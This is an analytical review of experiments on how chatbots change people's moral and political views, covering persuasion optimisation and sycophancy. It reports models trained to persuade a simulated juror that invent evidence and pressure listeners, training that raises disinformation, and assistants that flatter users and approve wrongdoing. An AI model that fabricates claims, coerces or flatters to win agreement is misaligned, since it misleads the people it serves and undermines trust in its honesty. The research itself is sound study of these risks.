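A sceptic will object that choosing a standard already means taking a side. The test of consistency favours the chatbot's argument only if species isn't a relevant difference between a pig and a child, which is much of what people disagree about. Blackburn's list of improvements includes sensitivity and maturity, but a farmer and an animal campaigner may disagree sharply about what a mature attitude to slaughter is. Even polling ethicists assumes that they know better than farmers do.

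The objection is correct about many standards, but people who disagree about a conclusion often agree about what would count as cheating. The farmer and the campaigner can both accept that a chatbot shouldn't invent facts about pigs, hide the best argument on the other side, or excuse in one case what it condemns in another just like it. Both can accept these rules without giving up their conclusions. Scientists with rival theories do something similar when they agree on an experiment before they know the result.

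Reflective equilibrium goes further in the same direction. Scanlon calls it "a level playing field" because it doesn't exclude any moral judgement or principle at the start, or guarantee that any will be accepted. Peter Singer and others object that such an accommodating method is nearly empty. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method doesn't let anyone treat a class of moral beliefs as justified before reflection begins. A believer who regards scripture as beyond revision would reject that condition, so the method isn't neutral towards everyone.

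The most widely shared standards tend to settle the fewest moral disagreements. The farmer and the campaigner could agree on every fact about how pigs live, hear each other out and correct their own inconsistencies, and still disagree about how to weigh a pig's suffering against the price of a family's dinner. To answer that question, a researcher has to use a standard that one of them may reject, and she should tell readers which standard she used.

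## Testing AI persuasion on moral judgements

Researchers can study moral persuasion without deciding which moral views are correct. They have a chatbot argue for one side of a moral question and measure how much people's views change. This tests whether a chatbot can change moral views at all, which was open to doubt because people tend to resist attempts to change their moral convictions and, in earlier research, said they distrusted moral advice from machines.

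### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. The rule-based chatbot argued from deontology, which holds that people must follow universal moral rules even when breaking one would do more good. The outcome-based chatbot argued from utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

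In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each one again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

Each dilemma asks whether a harmful act would be appropriate. Counting how often people say yes is a poor measure of their principles, because someone who approves of harming one person to save five may care a great deal about saving lives or may not mind harm much. Lyu and colleagues separated these possibilities with process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In the ten "incongruent" dilemmas, the harmful act does more good than bad, so the two principles conflict. In the ten "congruent" ones, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both principles reject it. As an invented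 example, a driver might swerve into a cyclist to avoid hitting five children (incongruent) or to avoid denting a parked car (congruent).

The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, an aversion to harm makes her reject the act with probability D. Otherwise she accepts it. This gives

share of congruent dilemmas rejected = U + (1 − U)D

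share of incongruent dilemmas rejected = (1 − U)D

and therefore

U = share of congruent rejected − share of incongruent rejected

D = share of incongruent rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject the harm in five of the ten incongruent dilemmas. Anna also rejects it in all ten congruent ones, so her U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. Ben rejects it in only six of the congruent ones, so his U is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and his D is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. They rejected the harm equally often in the incongruent dilemmas, but Anna cares more than Ben about both rules and outcomes. D can't be calculated when U is 1, because that would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant whose answers were perfectly utilitarian.

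Both groups moved towards their chatbot's principle. One unit in the table is roughly one standard deviation:

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (D) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological (D) | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian (U) | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian (U) | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

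Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, which are large effects for a psychology experiment. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or about 59 and 74 per cent of their initial size. Lyu and colleagues call this a slight decay, but the effect of debunking conspiracy theories hardly faded in two months.

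Participants judged the same dilemmas in each session, so some of the lasting change may come from remembering their earlier answers. A person who remembers deciding that the driver should swerve can repeat that answer without having changed her principles. New dilemmas in the last session would have been a better test of whether participants' principles had changed.

The second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The outcome-based chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and had no detectable effect on deontological ones.

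These participants also rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by raising deontological scores, reduced agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reductions in agreement were for freedom of choice on abortion (0.52 points), mandatory vaccination (0.44) and compulsory organ donation (0.43). They found no such effect of the outcome-based chatbot on any policy. Their explanation is that people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

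Each of these estimates multiplies the chatbot's effect on deontological scores by the link between those scores and policy views. Random assignment supports only the first. People with high scores may dislike new policies for other reasons, and the chatbot may have influenced their views in ways the calculation leaves out. The 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that average support for abortion rights fell by half a point.

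The rule-based chatbot seems to have turned people against abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, which is also an odd combination, since few moral outlooks oppose all three. The researchers presented every policy as new, and the deontological answer to every dilemma was to reject the act. Gawronski and colleagues argued in 2017 that answers to such dilemmas partly reflect a general preference for doing nothing. If the chatbot strengthened that preference, it would produce opposition to all three policies without making anyone more principled.

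### Whether moral changes last

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested persuasion on a live political issue. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights, or to no conversation. A week later they asked the same questions again. These are their most fully adjusted estimates, with the range of uncertainty for the later ones:

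| Measure | Effect straight after | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.088 | 0.087 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

None of the later effects is distinguishable from zero. The effects on warmth and willingness to act clearly shrank. The estimate for agreement, the closest of the three to a moral judgement, hardly changed, but it became much less certain because only 1,155 people came back, so that effect may or may not have lasted. Even the immediate effects are uncertain, because 12 per cent of people in the conversation group dropped out before answering, compared with 1.5 per cent in the other group. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, only the effect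 on willingness to act is still above zero.

Human canvassers have made such changes last longer. Crabtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

They also instructed the chatbot to match its arguments to each person's moral values, which it could read from a questionnaire. An argument from authority might cite medical associations, and one from loyalty might mention transgender veterans. GPT-4o made some adjustments, but in about nine out of ten conversations it still relied most on fairness. So, like public debate, it mostly favoured arguments about harm and fairness, though perhaps only because fairness is the obvious argument for this cause.

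In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that the effect of persuasion grew stronger over time. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. Instead of discussing the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

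If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. If the first rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, and average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though that result comes from only 26 people. The further movement after the conversation was not statistically significant in either direction, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time.

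A more serious problem is that the first rating decided which way the chatbot argued, so the chatbot always pushed in the same direction as regression to the mean. The main comparison, with undiscussed acts, doesn't remove this effect, because the researchers counted rises in those ratings as positive and falls as negative, so chance movements from the two ends of the scale cancelled out.

Teng and colleagues also ran a separate like-for-like check on acts with a first rating above 5. Ratings of these acts fell more after an argument for leniency than after neutral chat, which suggests a real immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the discussed acts held steady while those of the undiscussed acts fell. They take this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two narrowed, so the effect of arguing for leniency shrank when measured against the undiscussed acts,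 which are the proper comparison.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), Jordan Sheen's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, had the longest follow-up. Participants discussed legal markets in kidneys or free trade with an older model, GPT-3.5, which used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds changed attitudes initially, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. At seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect. At eighteen weeks, there was still a detectable effect when all the arguments were analysed together.

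A difference in statistical significance doesn't show that stories have lasting effects and principles don't, since one kind of argument can pass the test while the other just misses it, even if their effects are almost the same size. Sheen also found that people who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This finding may matter more, because these participants seem to have kept their new attitudes whether or not they could still give the reasons.

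### A third changed their verdict, or hardly anyone did

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem. Of the participants, 56 were aged 19 to 28 and 74 were aged 65 to 83. In one version, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants then read aloud from a video of ChatGPT arguing against whichever answer they had given.

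About a third of people reversed their verdict (32 per cent on the switch dilemma and 37 per cent on the footbridge dilemma). Older people did so more often than younger people (39 per cent against 23 on the switch, and 41 against 32 on the footbridge), though the age difference was not quite statistically significant. People who had found the question difficult were more likely to change their verdict, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

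The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument, and none that heard one from a human. Some people will change their answer to a hard question just because someone asks it again. Here, an experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before playing a video that argued against it, which strongly hinted that they should change it. And on the six-point scale, a step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. So the argument itself may have persuaded well under a third of participants.

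*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 266 Americans, came to the very different conclusion that people's opinions barely shifted. The 50 topics were controversial but not always moral, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups argued for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side, and in one of them the chatbot also had personal information about the participant. A third group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points with the standard chatbot, 0.93 with the personalised one and 0.75 with the statement.

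This result conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to. The averages ignore direction, so a person who moved a point away from the chatbot's view counts the same as one who moved a point towards it. They therefore can't show how much anyone was persuaded, or that nobody was. The comparison group also received an opposing argument, and Jansson and Strimling found that even a few sentences can move moral opinions. The study does suggest that ten minutes of debate adds little to a written statement.

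The chatbot changed its position more than the people did. By the end of the debates, GPT-4o's stated view had moved by an average of 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalised one, usually towards the user's. A chatbot that moves towards its user's view is probably a weak persuader, whichever side it starts on. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, had checked beforehand that their chatbots kept to their assigned principles.

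### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If people accept a moral recommendation because of the reasons given for it, the same recommendation without reasons should persuade them less. Landes and colleagues tested this in the last of three studies in Britain. All three used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

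The first two studies tested whether the adviser's standing matters. In the first, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. On a 100-point scale, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

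In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had told it to give half of them useless advice. It suggested that one participant with lazy teammates try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this chatbot far lower than the helpful version. Yet when it went on to give sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma, their judgements shifted about as much as those of people who had seen only good advice, so the expected source bias did not appear.

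The third study gave 663 people a selfish recommendation, such as selling the laptop online, and varied the reasons for it. One group read plausible reasons, for instance that the extra money could pay for education. The second read no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third was told that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points in the selfish direction, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. They conclude that people quickly check the advice for obvious faults and then defer to it if it "seems good enough". Krügel and colleagues found something similar in a life-and-death dilemma, where a recommendation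 from ChatGPT was as persuasive without a justification as with one.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that there was none, though. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for no reasons. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, about eight points here, so they could easily have missed a real gap of three.

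The laptop case is also a poor test of what reasons can do. The version without reasons already contained the main reason for selling online, the price difference, because it included the advice to sell "for more money" and repeated both prices. Spelling out what $100 can buy adds little. Reasons might matter more if they were new to people, as an argument about how farmed fish die might be.

If people check advice only for obvious faults, sound moral ideas have an advantage over nonsense but not over plausible mistakes, and a modern chatbot can defend either side of most moral questions without saying anything absurd. Such limited checking would also mean that much of the change in people's judgements in these experiments was moral deference, and none of them tested whether people had understood the reasons.

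### The missing experiment

Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study moved towards opposite principles depending on which chatbot they happened to get, which is good evidence that the choice of side matters. In the equation shift = a + bS + cF, this shows that a, the effect of arguing for either side, is well above zero. It doesn't show whether b, the extra shift from arguing for the right answer, is zero. Suppose two chatbots argue for opposite answers that are equally appealing. If a is 10 and b is 0, each group moves 10 points towards its chatbot's answer. If a is 8 and b is 4, the group whose chatbot argues for the right answer moves 12 points and the other moves 8. Each group follows its chatbot in both cases, but in the second the right answer gains support overall whenever the two chatbots have equal audiences.

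The sizes of the shifts also don't show whether the chatbots spread correct moral ideas or merely persuasive ones. In Lyu and colleagues' second study, one chatbot lowered the utilitarian score by 0.60 and the other raised it by 0.61. On the deontological score, the rule-based chatbot had an effect of 0.63 and the outcome-based one only 0.10 in the other direction. That difference might come from how the researchers worded the two sets of instructions, or from the appeal of a simple rule, as easily as from deontology being correct. And few people would say that either principle gives the right answer in all 20 dilemmas.

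Landes and colleagues' second study comes closer, because the same model wrote the advice for both sides of each dilemma. Their statistical model implies that altruistic advice moved people about 9 points on a scale from −50 to 50, and selfish advice about 18. If keeping one's promise to an uncle is the right thing to do, the wrong answer was twice as persuasive. However, people facing these dilemmas in the third study started, on average, about 25 points towards the altruistic end. If the same was true in the second study, altruistic advice could move people only 25 points further and achieved about a third of that, while selfish advice could move them 75 points and achieved about a quarter, so the right answer did better by that measure. Two dilemmas are also too few to separate the effect of soundness from the effects of other differences between the two pieces of advice.

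None of these studies ran the experiment that would measure b for moral ideas. In that experiment, researchers would choose many moral questions and decide beforehand, by a stated standard, which side of each was sound. The same chatbot would argue for a randomly assigned side with each participant, and a control group would talk about something unrelated. Independent raters would score how appealing each side was, so that the researchers could tell b from c. Weeks later, participants would judge both the old cases and new ones and explain their answers.

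The hardest part would be finding suitable questions. Lyu and colleagues' congruent dilemmas have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as that a driver shouldn't hit a cyclist to protect a parked car, so nearly everyone starts at the same end of the scale. On questions where people start near the middle, they usually disagree about which side is sound. The most useful questions would be unfamiliar ones that people are unsure about at first but come to agree on after long reflection. Researchers would have to establish that agreement before the experiment, without a chatbot's help.

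## Checking what is lost when a model is optimised to persuade

The chatbots in these moral experiments were ordinary models with a few added instructions. An operator who wanted to change minds could go further by recording thousands of conversations, finding which replies persuaded people, and training a model to produce more replies like them. This training rewards only persuasiveness, so if AI tends to spread whatever persuades best, that should be easiest to see in models trained this way.

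### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of the question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). It covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political positions that were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A model with web access checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

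The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points. Several changes made it more persuasive, and most of those also made its claims less accurate:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
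| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not reliably above zero | +4.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

Open models are ones anyone can download and modify. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them comes from OpenAI's later training, which outsiders can't inspect. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added only 0.4 points, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

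Combining the most effective settings produced a shift of 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average condition. So people received, on average, roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, a much smaller share than in the debunking research.

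Hackenburg and colleagues think information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, mainly explains the differences in persuasiveness. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim went with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, and density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between all the versions they tested. The evidence is less exact than these figures suggest, since the correlation between density and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.99. No one varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so a chatbot that recites statistics may also persuade people just by sounding more authoritative.

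If the density of facts does matter, AI has an obvious advantage over people, who can't produce 25 relevant facts in nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### How a reward for changing minds selects replies

The method in the third row of the table needs no change to the chatbot itself. Hackenburg and colleagues used it as follows:

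1. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, given the conversation so far.
2. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies.
3. The predictor gave each draft a score.
4. The participant saw only the draft with the highest score.

The score contains nothing about accuracy, but accuracy can still change. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Let r be the correlation between a draft's score and its accuracy. Then, if the relationship is a straight line,

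expected change in accuracy = 1.63 × r

again in standard deviations. If r is zero, picking the most persuasive draft leaves accuracy alone. If r is −0.1, accuracy falls by 0.16 standard deviations, although nobody wanted a less accurate chatbot. The same formula works for any other quality of a reply, such as its warmth or its length.

Packing more claims into a reply could make r negative. A draft with ten claims will tend to be more persuasive than one with three, but once a model has used the best-established facts, the claims it adds are less likely to be accurate. Inaccurate claims would then spread by hitch-hiking on dense replies, just as people copy the footballer's haircut because they admire his skill.

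Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one large model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since training on successful conversations made the open models more accurate and no less persuasive.

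Reinforcement learning is a more powerful way to use the same reward. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts it to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Each round starts from the model as adjusted in the previous round, so small tendencies can build up.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in this way to act as prosecutors. The cases were real trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another AI model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

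A sceptical juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10 per cent. The smaller prosecutor model raised this by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most closely associated with success, but so was logical argument. The reward strengthened any tactic that worked, whether honest or dishonest.

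Deliberate lying doesn't fully explain why the models invented evidence. As training went on, they got worse at recognising invented evidence when the researchers asked them about it directly. Training them to recognise it brought their accuracy on that test close to perfect, but they used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Penalising each such tactic more than halved their number, though persuasiveness then grew by only about a quarter. The best results came from models trained first to imitate honest speeches by a stronger model and then with the penalty.

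A simulated juror is a poor guide to how a human would react. "I urge you to update your belief" may work on a language model that has to report a number but annoy a person. Wei and colleagues also used the same model as the juror and as the auditor, which identified bad tactics and triggered the penalties, so some of the improvement could come from tactics that the auditor misses.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern with other simulated audiences. Training that raised a political candidate's vote share by 4.9 per cent came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. With real people, picking the best of 12 replies reduced the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 points. But picking replies is a weaker method than reinforcement learning, which none of these studies tested on human listeners.

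### Whether dense information means good evidence

The results of Hackenburg and colleagues also support a more hopeful reading. Facts persuaded people more than stories or appeals to their values did, and about 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. If people change their minds when they learn something relevant, persuasiveness partly depends on evidence, and the side with more evidence should have an advantage.

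This is right about what listeners respond to, and it counts against the idea that AI persuades by psychological trickery. But the number of claims in a conversation is a poor measure of the evidence for a position. The researchers gave the models positions from both left and right, and a capable model can find two dozen facts for nearly any of them. A high tax on meat would reduce emissions and probably spare some animals, but it would also cost poor families more and cut sales for farmers. A chatbot can expand on either the benefits or the harms. In the equation shift = a + bS + cF, a higher density of claims therefore mostly raises a, the effect of arguing for either side.

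Dense information would raise b, the bonus for being right, if the wrong side ran out of things to say. But the wrong side can keep going with invented or careless claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that listeners penalised a chatbot for making them. In the conspiracy experiments, too, truth gained an advantage when an instruction to be accurate limited what the model could claim. So dense information probably does favour the better-supported side, but only if someone other than the listener enforces accuracy. Even then, a chatbot can mislead listeners with true facts, and this is as easy with 25 facts as with two.

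### When there are no facts to check

Many of the 707 positions involved values as well as facts, and participants reported opinions rather than factual beliefs, so the study shows that AI can change opinions that involve values. It is unclear whether information density would matter as much on a purely moral question, since someone who knows how assisted dying works and is still undecided has fewer new facts to learn. In Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma, a recommendation without reasons did about as well as one with reasons.

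One of the eight instructions told the model to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position as an expression of the listener's own core values. This did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Perhaps matching arguments to values is less effective than psychologists had hoped, or perhaps models do it badly. Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot, for example, kept returning to fairness whatever its listener valued.

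The same formula applies to soundness as to accuracy, because it doesn't depend on what the quality is. The most persuasive draft will be more or less sound than average depending on the sign of r. For moral arguments, nobody knows that sign. It could be positive if people recognise good moral reasons, but it could also be negative. For example, some of 12 drafts of an argument about farmed shrimp might admit that scientists are unsure what a shrimp feels. If confident drafts persuade better, users will never see the ones that admit this uncertainty, and a fact-checker may find nothing wrong with the winning draft.

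Some of the safeguards might also carry over. Wei and colleagues' list of bad tactics includes threats, social punishment and making the listener dependent, and an auditor can recognise these without knowing who is right about shrimp. The penalty reduced these coercive tactics more than it reduced distortions of fact. But a moral argument can mislead in ways not on the list, such as by comparing two cases that differ in an important respect.

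### Selecting for approval instead

Most people who discuss a moral problem with a chatbot are talking to a general assistant, not one built to change their mind. Developers train these assistants partly on which replies people rate highly. Selecting for high ratings rather than persuasion tends to produce sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that will probably say yes both to a user who asks whether films are getting longer and to one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

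The same thing happens with moral questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models approved of the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of cases.

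In one of the experiments that followed, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after the sycophantic replies, compared with 75 per cent after the critical ones.

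These results apply to morality more directly than findings about political facts do, since they concern people's judgements of their own conduct. However, there was no neutral chatbot, so the gap combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Nobody established who had behaved badly in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The other experiments avoided this uncertainty by using invented versions of forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The effects there were larger, but participants only imagined being the person at fault.

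Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Similarly, people in the first conspiracy experiments gave better ratings to the chatbot that argued for their theory. A developer who selects for high ratings or repeat visits will therefore tend to select for agreement. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already.

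In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as abortion and gun rights. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the validation, but it was the one-sided facts that made them more extreme. Facts can therefore entrench an opinion or change it, depending on which ones the chatbot selects.

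Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones, in both moral and personal conversations. People may notice flattery when a questionnaire asks about it but overlook it when the chatbot is taking their side.

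Someone who mistakes a flatterer for an impartial judge can become very sure of herself. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent confident that she was right to read her daughter's diary. She has a frank friend who would agree with her 80 per cent of the time if she was right and 40 per cent of the time if she was wrong. The friend's agreement should double her odds, raising her confidence to 75 per cent. A chatbot that agrees 95 per cent of the time whether she was right or wrong gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 60 per cent. If she gives its agreement the same weight as her friend's, three conversations in which it agrees will raise her confidence to 92 per cent.

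### Why approval slows new moral ideas

If people become surer of the views they already hold, fewer of them will switch when they meet someone who disagrees. In the first section's model, concern for animals took about 230 rounds to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. If sycophantic chatbots halved the probability of switching in both directions, it would take about 460. The idea would still prevail, but twice as many generations of pigs would live and die before it did. The same change would delay an unsound idea that was going to prevail just as much, so a person's view of the delay ought to depend on which ideas she expects to prevail.

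Training on approval can also favour common views over rare ones. Suppose nine in ten users think it is fine to eat farmed fish, and everyone gives high ratings to replies they agree with. If the model can't tell which view a user holds, training on these ratings will push it to defend eating farmed fish in nearly every conversation, because that reply is more likely to be rated highly. The critical view will then appear in much less than 10 per cent of replies, although 10 per cent of users hold it, which amounts to a conformity bias.

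A model that can guess the user's view will instead agree with each user. *AI Pandering* examines this behaviour in ChatGPT and Grok, using invented users with different politics. The minority view then keeps its supporters but reaches few new people, because the chatbot rarely expresses it to those who don't already hold it. They might still hear it from friends. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report from five studies, one lasting three weeks, that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If it makes talking to friends feel like more effort, people may hear less disagreement from them too.

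Experiments support the first steps of this account, that people prefer agreement and that agreement makes them surer. The claim that this slows the spread of new moral ideas is conjecture, because nobody has followed a moral idea through a population of chatbot users. Ordinary chatbots may not be sycophantic enough to have this effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who leaned in opposite directions on a question became closer in how certain they were after talking to a standard chatbot, but did not reliably do so after talking to a version the researchers had made more sycophantic.

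## Finding out who decides which side an AI argues

A sycophantic chatbot argues for whatever its user already thinks. Operators can also pick the side, and people worried about this before ChatGPT existed. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo quoted another LessWrong writer, Wei Dai, who imagined software that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and produce the arguments most likely to convince a given audience.

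Kokotajlo asked what would happen if rival ideologies had such software. Each would get better at winning converts and keeping members. If their tools were equally good, the balance between them might not change. But he expected larger ideologies to build better tools because they have more money and data, so a few powerful ideologies would displace the rest. He also considered a more hopeful outcome, in which the correct side wins more often once every side can argue well. He thought this improbable because two decades of the internet hadn't had that effect.

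He labelled the post speculation and expected change to be slow and defences to improve too. The argument relies heavily on unequal access to the tools. Almost anyone can now use a persuasive model, but a few companies still decide what the leading models will and won't argue.

### Developers, deployers and users

Suppose a supermarket offers customers a recipe assistant. The developer of the underlying model has trained it in habits such as giving both sides of a dispute about animals. The supermarket's system prompt tells it to reassure anyone uneasy about meat. A customer asks how long to roast a joint of pork, and the treatment of pigs never comes up. If she had asked a general chatbot whether to eat pork at all, she might have heard a good case against it.

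The developer, the supermarket and the customer each have some control over what the assistant argues. The developer's training limits what the supermarket's system prompt can make the assistant say, which is why GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to. The system prompt limits what the customer hears, but she can close the assistant and ask elsewhere.

### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

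The best test of an operator's power to choose which side an AI argues comes from elections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of two opposing candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts, and that participants knew it would try to persuade them. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after a three-round conversation that took about six minutes.

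The table shows the shifts among people who initially opposed the chatbot's side. The election figures come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and the ballot measure result comes from Petrova (2025), *AI can change political opinions*.

| Vote | Participants | Sides | Shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris or Trump | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
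| Canadian election, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney or Poilievre | About 10 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | About 10 |
| Legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts | About 500 | For or against | Nearly 15 among sceptics who heard the case for it |

Supporters of legalising psychedelics who heard the case against it also became considerably less supportive. Of the four votes, this was the closest to a moral question and produced the largest shift. Petrova notes that the issue divided people less along party lines, so they may have had less reason to defend an existing view.

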